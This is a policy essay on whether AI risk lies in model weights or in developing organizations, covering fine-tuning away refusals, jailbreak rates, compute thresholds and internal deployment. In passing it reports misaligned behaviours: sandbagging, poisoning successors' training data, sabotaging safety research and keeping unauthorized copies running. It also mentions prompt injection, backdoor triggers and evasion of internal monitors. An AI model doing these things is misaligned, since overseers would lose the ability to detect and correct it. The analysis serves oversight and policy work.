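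The model's hacking ability improved much less. After the team trained it on 264 practice challenges, its scores on professional-level challenges rose by an amount within the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security and came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges at least once. An attacker searching a private copy of some code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

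OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" level in either field, and the company then released the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their work. Their training sets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. They also compared a version of gpt-oss retrained to be dangerous with rival open models they had not retrained, which someone could have made more dangerous. They warned that a series of releases that each added only a little risk could together bring open models to a dangerous level.

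The reassuring part of the study holds up less well now than the rest. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had tested was well below the "High" level in hacking. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability so far, in Mythos Preview and in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 also suggests that further training can improve a model more than it improved gpt-oss. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Z.ai is an established developer and may have spent far more than the attacker in the OpenAI study. But GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so other well-funded groups had a similar starting point.

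Modifying a model usually costs far less than creating it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses a survey of ways to improve a finished model. Most of them raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues conclude that people who modify models can make rules on the original developer ineffective. They also say that verifiable cases of real harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, although they wrote before the incidents of 2026.

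Some safeguards are so weak that an attacker can bypass them without altering the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Stronger refusals would help only partly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

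O'Brien and colleagues tested whether leaving knowledge out of the pretraining data works better than adding safeguards afterward. Their filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing biology. Other researchers had undone earlier post-training safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated the main alternative the team tested.

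So a developer can build some safety into the weights, and copies of the weights will keep it. This is a limited exception to the fourth premise. Each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who can do that much could cheaply do more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since the harmless substitute they used, together with its tests, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. None of their defences survived an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information. The models were also small and far less capable than the leading open ones.

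The filter also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the text in several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, developers have a promising way to make open-weight models less useful for biological weapons, but nothing comparable yet for hacking.

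### How long a developer's control lasts

A developer that keeps its weights secure still controls access to a capability only temporarily. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, an attacker whom the developer has refused can use that model instead. The developer's choices about access and safeguards can therefore protect people only until open-weight models catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag with an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was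 177 days behind.

The lag is often longer on other tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability. CAISI, using its own measure, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 trails the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). AISI and Barry looked only at hacking and found open-weight models 6-7 months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

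| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the differences come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a model can do in practice. For cyberattacks, the hacking figures matter more than the general ones. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months was down from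 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025.

These figures start from the day a closed model became available to the public. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have had equally good models in private before that. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for two months before selling access to it, and an open-weight model catches up five months after the sale begins. The developer would have had the capability for seven months before everyone else could download it. A theft or leak could end that period early.

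Developers and governments can make use of the lag, which AISI describes as a period in which people defending computer systems can prepare. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. Once a software company repairs one of these flaws, GLM-5.3 cannot exploit it on an updated computer. In this case the developer's restrictions reduced the risk even though they could not keep the hazard contained.

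### Distillation and independent rediscovery

The short lag also suggests an objection to the artifact view. If several developers can produce the same capability within months of one another, the danger is not tied to any one set of weights. AISI recorded its large jumps of April 2026 in models from two rival companies that had not published their weights. A developer can work from published methods and from the knowledge of the people it hires.

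A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a large number of questions to a stronger model and training its own model to give similar answers. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and an ordinary customer account may give it enough access. A company could therefore secure its weights perfectly and still have some of its model's capabilities copied.

It is uncertain how much distillation can transfer. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered the model "somewhat distilled" and thought it probably did better on tests than in practical use. His best guess was that it was six months behind the closed frontier. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models, and a headline in The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason. None of this is direct evidence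 of how Moonshot trained the model. Still, a distilled model can only learn from the answers it receives, and those will contain little about hacking if the stronger model refuses to help with it or the developer blocks such requests. O'Brien and colleagues mention an experiment on very small models in which researchers used distillation on filtered data to avoid transferring an unwanted capability.

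Defenders of the artifact view can reply that a rebuilt capability ends up in a new set of weights, which people can copy, modify and run without the developer's involvement, just as they could with the first set. GLM-5.3 was as easy to download as it would have been if Z.ai had stolen its weights.

This reply works, but the artifact view must then claim that the hazard lies in every model with the dangerous capability, whoever trained it, and that securing one company's files only delays the day when such a model is freely available. A government acting on this argument would have to examine open-weight models that catch up with the frontier as well as the closed models that define it. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for their hacking ability, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that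 it does not so far cover open ones.

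## Why the same weights can be more or less dangerous

The artifact view, which locates the danger in the model, depends on the model being stable enough to test and regulate. Regulators would have to be able to identify a dangerous model and say roughly how dangerous it is, whoever is running it. This is harder because a model's abilities can change a great deal while its weights stay the same, and developers can change the weights without renaming the model.

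### Two scores from one set of weights

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with ARC Prize's standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

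The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same change raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to the scaffolding, since the weights were the same.

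OpenAI had already investigated the problem in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explained that the official software threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again on every turn. Two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products fixed this and raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

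Outsiders can make the same kind of improvement. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with its own software and reported a score of 99.95 per cent, compared with the official score of 30.16 per cent.

| Model | Standard setup | Other setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3%, with OpenAI's settings |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9%, adapted to OpenAI's models |
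| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100%, adapted to OpenAI's models |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5%, adapted to Google's models |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95%, in Strands Agents' own run |

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defends its standard setup by arguing that leaving out each company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason for ranking models this way, but the higher score is more useful for judging danger, because an attacker has no reason to choose software that makes the model lose track of its task.

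Even the ranking of models depends on the setup. With the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 per cent. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, where the figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapted runs, GPT-6.2 scores 100 per cent and Fable 5.2 scores 97.7 per cent.

Puzzle games differ greatly from cyberattacks, but both require a model to keep track of a plan over many steps. Most of gpt-oss's failures in Wallace and colleagues' hacking tests had little to do with security, and better scaffolding could plausibly have prevented many of the failures.

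### Thinking time, tools and extra copies

A developer or user can also give a model more computing power for each question (inference compute), which lets it reason for longer before it answers. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at its "low" reasoning setting, 38.6 at "medium", 54.8 at "high" and 62.7 at "max". With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2, higher than at "low". With the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting. How much extra reasoning helps therefore depends on the software around the model.

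General rankings also depend on thinking time. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index only at its highest setting and ties with its rivals one setting lower.

Tools can add abilities of a different kind. In one setup, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model wrote programs for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize says the results reflect the joint performance of the model and its tools. A better model may also get more out of the same tool. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files during the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

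Davidson, Denain and colleagues made the general point before these models existed, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023). The paper surveyed five kinds of improvement to a finished model: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data. It compared them by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques had a gain above five, the result that Williams and colleagues cite, and some had a gain above 20. With a technique that has a gain of five, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

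These figures come from Davidson and colleagues' review of existing results, not from new experiments, and the gains varied from task to task. Some of the techniques, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, also change the weights. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that a finished model can be improved cheaply than that it can be improved without changing its weights. The later ARC-AGI-3 results support the second claim more directly.

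Running many copies of a model is another way to get more from the same weights. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a model succeeds at a task 1 per cent of the time, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 attempts give more than 99 per cent. An attacker who runs the copies at the same time can make all the attempts in the time one takes.

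Real attempts are not fully independent, because every copy has the same weights and tends to share the same blind spots. If a model never finds the right approach, running a thousand copies will not help. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked. That is easy with many cyberattacks, because the attacker can see whether they got into the computer, but testing a design for a new molecule may take weeks in a laboratory.

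Copies can also divide a large job. One could search a program for flaws while others write code to exploit them. This saves time, although the copies may repeat one another's work or pass on mistakes.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Safeguards can make the same weights less dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5" with some safeguards lifted, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives the same account. Other statements in Anthropic's announcement are consistent with the two models sharing weights. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly. It also said the two perform effectively the same in the more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions in which no request goes to a weaker model.

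In the remaining sessions, the difference can be very large. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks in a mode that blocked forbidden requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and its classifiers kept it from making any progress. The company describes Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Approved partners can therefore use the model for hacking work that the classifiers block for ordinary customers.

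Those tests show this only for customers who do not try to get round the classifiers, since nobody in them tried to. In separate trials, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

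Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the hacking safeguards still in place. It suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. During the suspension, the weights were as capable as before, but customers could not use them.

A customer who uses Fable 5 is using the main model, the classifiers and sometimes Opus 4.8. A thief would need only the main model, so for hacking purposes, stealing Fable 5 would amount to stealing Mythos 5.

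President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, similarly classified models by what people could get out of them, regardless of how the developer offered them. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included models with dangerous abilities, even if the developer supplied them with safeguards against using those abilities, and models that someone could easily modify to have such abilities.

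### When a changed model counts as a new one

Names are a poor guide to whether two models are the same. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two names for one underlying model. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept the name V4.1 Flash when it updated the model about five weeks after release. ARC Prize lists the two versions separately. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test, the September version scored 72.9 per cent and the October version scored 78.1.

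The strictest rule would treat any change to the weights as creating a new model. A computer could easily check for changes by comparing two files number by number. But the rule would require a new approval for even a minor correction, or for compressing the weights, which changes almost all of the numbers while leaving most of the model's abilities intact.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but GLM-5.3 is better at hacking. A rule that treated all versions of a base model as the same model would not distinguish between them.

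California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, quotes the bill's final wording.

Most fine-tuning costs under 1 per cent as much as the original training and falls far below the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1 per cent is 10^24, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. A lawmaker would also have to decide whether to add successive rounds together, since two rounds of 2 × 10^25 operations each would pass the threshold only when combined.

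Combined models raise a similar difficulty. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that powerful AI systems now use several base models joined by other software. Suppose a company trains four models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and sells a product that uses all four. It has used 1.6 × 10^26 operations in total, but no single model has reached 10^26.

Under the artifact view, the most natural rule is to treat a model as new when a change could alter the findings of its last safety assessment. Each update has to be compared with the version that evaluators last assessed rather than the previous update, because ten updates that each raise a score by two points raise it by twenty in total. The drawback is that nobody can be sure what a change has done without rerunning the tests.

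### Counting operations up to 10^26

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 defined a covered model as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with less compute if that amount was enough to expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model above the threshold. The final version dropped this alternative and added a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million.

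The May version was meant to cover capable models that better training methods can produce with less compute. The final version was meant to exclude models that need a lot of compute but have become cheap to train as prices fall. From 2027 a state agency would have set the number of operations, while changing the $100 million figure would have required a new statute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that no research identifies 10^26 operations as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly treated the number as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it.

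They also list several difficulties with the counting itself:

- Developers use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data, for new ones. A lawmaker has to decide whether the computing power spent on writing it counts.
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved point, so the developer performs some of the work twice. Some experimental techniques also consume computing power without improving the model.
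- A future model may keep learning after release. If all the computing power used to run it counted as training, a popular model might pass the threshold simply because many people used it.
- A developer might use a covered model to discover a better architecture, meaning a better basic design for a neural network, and then train a powerful successor below the threshold. A lawmaker could treat the successor as covered because of how it came about, but would then have to decide what to do if people had contributed much of the idea.

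An invented example shows how much the first two can matter. The table gives the operations that a developer used for one model, in units of 10^25, so the threshold of 10^26 appears as 10. The narrow rule includes only the operations that led directly to the final weights, while the broad rule includes every operation the developer used to produce them.

| Work | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
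| Pretraining that led to the final weights | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Post-training | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pretraining repeated after failures | – | 0.8 |
| Synthetic data written by an older model | – | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | **10.5** |

The law would cover this model under the broad rule but not under the narrow one, and there is a reasonable case for each. A crash mid-training does not make a model more capable, which favours the narrow rule. But synthetic data can pass on what the older model learned, and a developer could avoid the narrow rule by moving more of its work into data generation. A compromise that counted the synthetic data but not the repeated work would give 9.7, just below the threshold.

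Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such choices to cause practical problems. States could adopt different rules, so the same model might be covered in California but exempt in New York. Companies would have an incentive to stay just under the threshold, and regulators might respond by auditing their training methods, which would cost both of them a lot without a matching gain in safety.

### Compute as a first filter

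*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives practical reasons for using compute in the definition. A developer can measure compute, an authority can verify it, and both can estimate it before training begins, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested. Compute also tends to rise with capability, and many people consider it harder to manipulate than the number of parameters or the size of the training data. The paper acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a definition two steps removed from risk can drift from its purpose. In 2025 the Institute for Law and AI preferred compute thresholds to ones based on facts about the developer.

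The counting problems alone are not a strong reason to abandon compute thresholds. In the invented example, the broad total is about a quarter larger than the narrow one, so the choice of rule matters only for models near the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations under the narrow rule exceeds the threshold under either rule. A legislature could choose one rule, perhaps an imperfect one, and publish it.

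The objection that training compute no longer tracks capability closely enough is harder to answer. Even a well-drafted rule for counting training operations leaves out the computing power that a user later spends on each answer. A better architecture found by AI would cause the same problem on a larger scale, since capable models could then appear well below any threshold set today.

The harm from covering a few harmless models by mistake depends on what the rules require once a model crosses the compute threshold. If the developer only has to notify an authority and run some tests, the mistake does little harm. If nobody may use the model until the authority approves it, the mistake could delay a useful product for months. Missing a dangerous model is serious in both cases, so a compute threshold works best alongside a way to cover capable models that fall below it, as the May 2024 version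 of SB 1047 tried to do.

Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer a trigger based on spending, concede that nobody has yet devised a better one based on a property of models.

### The upper limit that the weights set

The weights still make a large difference to what a model can do. With ARC Prize's official setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent. Even with OpenAI's better settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the company's estimate for the average human tester. Each set of weights therefore has a range of possible performance, and the top of that range differs from model to model.

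The top of the range matters most for safety, and evaluators try to estimate it by giving a model good tools, plenty of time and many attempts. Wallace and colleagues went further with gpt-oss and trained it to stop refusing. Even a thorough evaluation gives only a minimum for what the model can do, because someone may later find a better method. Treating Opus 5's official ARC-AGI-3 score as its limit would have underestimated it by about 70 points. Mowshowitz also warns of sandbagging in GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that sandbags deliberately performs below its ability, so a test would understate what it can do.

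Evaluators can allow a margin for later improvements, but a cautious margin would be very wide. To cover every model that a twentyfold gain could raise to the equivalent of 10^26 operations, a law would have to apply from 5 × 10^24 operations. It would then cover many more models, and nobody would ever improve most of them that much.

The artifact view is therefore wrong that a model has one fixed level of danger that a single test before release can measure. Its claim about copies still holds, because anyone who has a copy can usually make it more capable by adding scaffolding, much of which is free.

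A developer has much more influence over how dangerous its model is if the model is closed, because it then sets customers' access limits and safeguards. It can also run more copies than almost anyone who stole the weights could afford, give them more time to think, and connect them to its own code and computers, all before anyone outside the company has used the model.

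## The case that the danger lies in the developing organization

Someone who holds the organization view can argue for it in four steps:

1. Some serious hazards do not come from any property of a single model.
2. Others depend on decisions about training, access and security that the developer makes again and again.
3. Only the developer can see and control most of those decisions.
4. Judging the risk therefore means judging the firm's conduct as a whole.

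Ball and Ramakrishnan give the fullest defence of the first step, with five examples. Ball had made the case for the other steps a few months earlier, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He noted that developers change their models' weights almost every week to add features or fix faults. He also listed safety tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security weaknesses and making a model harder to trick. He concluded that rules should cover a firm's business and research practices and all of its models, including those it uses only internally.

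A model can also face new attacks after its release. When hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government offices use a model, attackers keep looking for ways to turn it against them, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read (prompt injection). Someone may also have planted messages in the training data that make the model misbehave when it later receives a certain signal. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such attacks could do great damage even if the model itself had no catastrophic abilities, because so many other systems would rely on it. The developer has to keep finding and repairing these weaknesses for as long as people use the model.

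### Five hazards and the substitution test

Suppose a developer discovers a much more efficient way to train models, and a foreign government steals it because the developer guarded it badly. Changing the weights of the developer's own models would make no difference to the risk, because the government would gain just as much if those models were weak or if the developer had not yet used the method. Moving the secret to a developer with better security would reduce the risk. The harm would still come through a model, but one that the government built.

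Someone who steals a secret rather than a model's weights still needs computing power and time to train a model, but can use the secret for every later model too. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a government would find it hard to specify in advance which secrets need protection, and that trying to do so might reveal something useful to foreign spies.

Their second example is a firm that does not vet its staff properly and hires someone who sabotages its safety systems. The saboteur might disable the software that monitors what AI agents do on the company's computers. If the firm replaced its model with an equally capable one, the monitoring would remain disabled. If it sold a copy of the old model to another company, the buyer's monitoring would still work. The hazard therefore stays with the firm, although disabling the monitoring would do little harm if the firm had only weak models.

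Quietly abolishing a governance check also does no immediate harm. Suppose a committee must approve any new model before it may edit the company's training code, and executives secretly dissolve that committee. Harm follows only if a later model misbehaves in a way the committee would have prevented.

Some changes to a firm's rules are public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, lists revisions since September 2023. Anthropic also logs changes on its website, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 and, a month later, an expanded procedure for staff to report breaches. Outsiders can learn from such a log that a rule has changed, but not how closely staff follow it.

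Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that privately uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. The same weights would be less risky in a firm that capped the size of each trade and had a person approve unusual ones. Changing the weights would also affect the risk, but neither a stronger nor a weaker model would clearly be safer. A stronger one might find ways to manipulate prices, and a weaker one might place ruinous orders by mistake. The hazard requires a model with access to a lot of money, but the developer need not release it, so a safety test at release would miss the danger.

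Their last example pairs a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data with a much weaker model that has some. Neither is very dangerous alone, but together they might help someone make a weapon. This is plausible, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biological facts that someone else supplied. Replacing either model with a harmless one would remove the danger, and so would keeping the two apart, which is up to the firm. But anyone who stole both models could connect them anywhere. The example is a good reason to assess a firm's models together, and someone who holds the artifact view could accept that.

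Of the five risks, only the stolen secret clearly doesn't depend on the firm having a dangerous model. The sabotage and the abolished check both depend on one, though it could be any dangerous model, including one the public has never heard of. Ball and Ramakrishnan present all three as risks that do not derive from features of models at all. They are right that nobody could discover these risks by examining a model, but that doesn't make the firm's models irrelevant to how much harm the risks can do.

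### What models do before release

Internal deployment matters most to the organization view because the developer then makes, uses and supervises the model. It may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a model in August 2026 that it did not plan to release, and said it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions of this kind.

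A model often has more freedom inside the company than outside. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers do research with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Some employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions, so one of them could make it act harmfully, either deliberately or by writing a bad prompt. A customer's chatbot normally has none of this access, even if it has the same weights.

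Developers already rely on their models for a great deal of work. Kwon and Casper report that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. The paper also reports that Anthropic used Mythos widely internally during the later stages of the model's development, and that staff using Mythos Preview became four times as productive on average.

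According to *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), OpenAI's research division was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Supervision becomes harder as this ratio rises. Suppose a person needs one hour to check a day of an agent's work properly. Checking would then take nearly 40 per cent of each person's eight-hour day, and more than three-quarters if the ratio doubled. A firm in that position might check less of the work, slow down, or have other models do the checking. Its choice would greatly affect the risk, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

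A model that helps build other models can also pass its faults on to them. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed eight paths by which a misaligned model could cause serious harm. Most concern what the model could do inside the company, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, poisoning its successors' training data, or keeping a copy of itself running without permission. If a model had already poisoned its successor's training data, deleting it would not undo the damage, which would be in the successor's weights. An investigator might have to trace which model did which work over several generations, and only the company would have the records.

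Public release does not end these risks. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work such as AI research inside the company, whether or not customers can also use it. A model that has passed every test for public release could still make a dangerous change to the company's training code.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, argues that tests just before release come too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three dangers that such tests do little about: theft, misuse by employees, and AI agents pursuing goals that nobody intended, possibly during training. METR recommends that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before they let many of their staff use a model.

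METR also makes a point in favour of the artifact view. A developer can end customers' misuse of a dangerous model by withdrawing it from sale, and can end internal misuse by no longer using it, but must still guard the weights against theft for as long as they exist.

### What outsiders can see

When a model is on sale, its customers report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Kwon and Casper point out that none of this happens with a purely internal model, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to disclose. In other dangerous industries, government oversight starts much earlier. American nuclear power stations have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed plans for clinical trials before starting them.

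Developers have disclosed more over time, although mostly on their own terms. Outsiders would probably not have heard of Model 2 without the periodic risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. But such reports leave many questions open. After Anthropic reported three security incidents in 2026, US Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company for details. A follow-up letter from his office complained that the company had not fully answered. Casar still wanted to know which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

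Developers sometimes let outside experts look more closely. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to work with AI companies on regular assessments of loss-of-control risk for each company as a whole, rather than for one model at a time. The developer is therefore not quite the only one who can see its internal decisions, but outsiders can see them only by invitation and cannot change them.

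Some secrecy is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of a firm's safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them, and that news of a large shift of computing power to internal research could make rivals speed up. They suggest giving the public a summary and giving regulators and trusted auditors the details.

A more drastic idea is to make developers release their models. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, in which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea but would also require that the public have access to a model for at least 90 days before the developer uses it to build a successor.

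Patel's condition would let outsiders find faults in a model before it could pass them on to its successor. It would also give more people access to a dangerous model sooner, which is a serious drawback if the model is very good at hacking. A developer that thought a model too dangerous to release could not use it to build the next one. That might slow development considerably or tempt the developer to release the model anyway.

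### Competition and incentives

The case for blaming incentives starts from the possibility that a developer bears only part of the harm it could prevent. Suppose a security upgrade would prevent $200 million in expected harm, of which $20 million would fall on the developer and $180 million on other people. If the upgrade would delay a new model and cost the developer $50 million in sales, the developer would lose more than it saved. It therefore has a financial reason to skip an upgrade that would benefit society.

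Competition can make this worse because firms lose more by delaying. Kwon and Casper list precautions that a very capable internal model would need, including computers with no internet connection, monitoring for disloyal staff and checks on every supplier of software and equipment. These precautions are expensive and slow the work down, while a firm that gets a powerful internal model first can use it to speed up research and help build the next one. Kwon and Casper conclude that firms have a strong incentive to accept more security risk, but they present no data.

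There is good evidence that the incentive exists. Liberty quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, as saying that before its general release, Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. He said using the model had made his team so productive that it moved some plans forward by six months. A firm that expects such gains has a reason to put a new model to work quickly. This does not prove that OpenAI skipped any precautions.

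Firms have sometimes resisted the pressure to release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. But a developer that holds a model back can still use it internally, and may gain more from that use while its rivals have nothing as good. So a delayed release is weak evidence that a firm is equally cautious about how it uses the model itself.

Evidence from staff is mixed in quality. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. Employees know things that outsiders don't, but those who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, and these sources are a small fraction of the two companies' staff.

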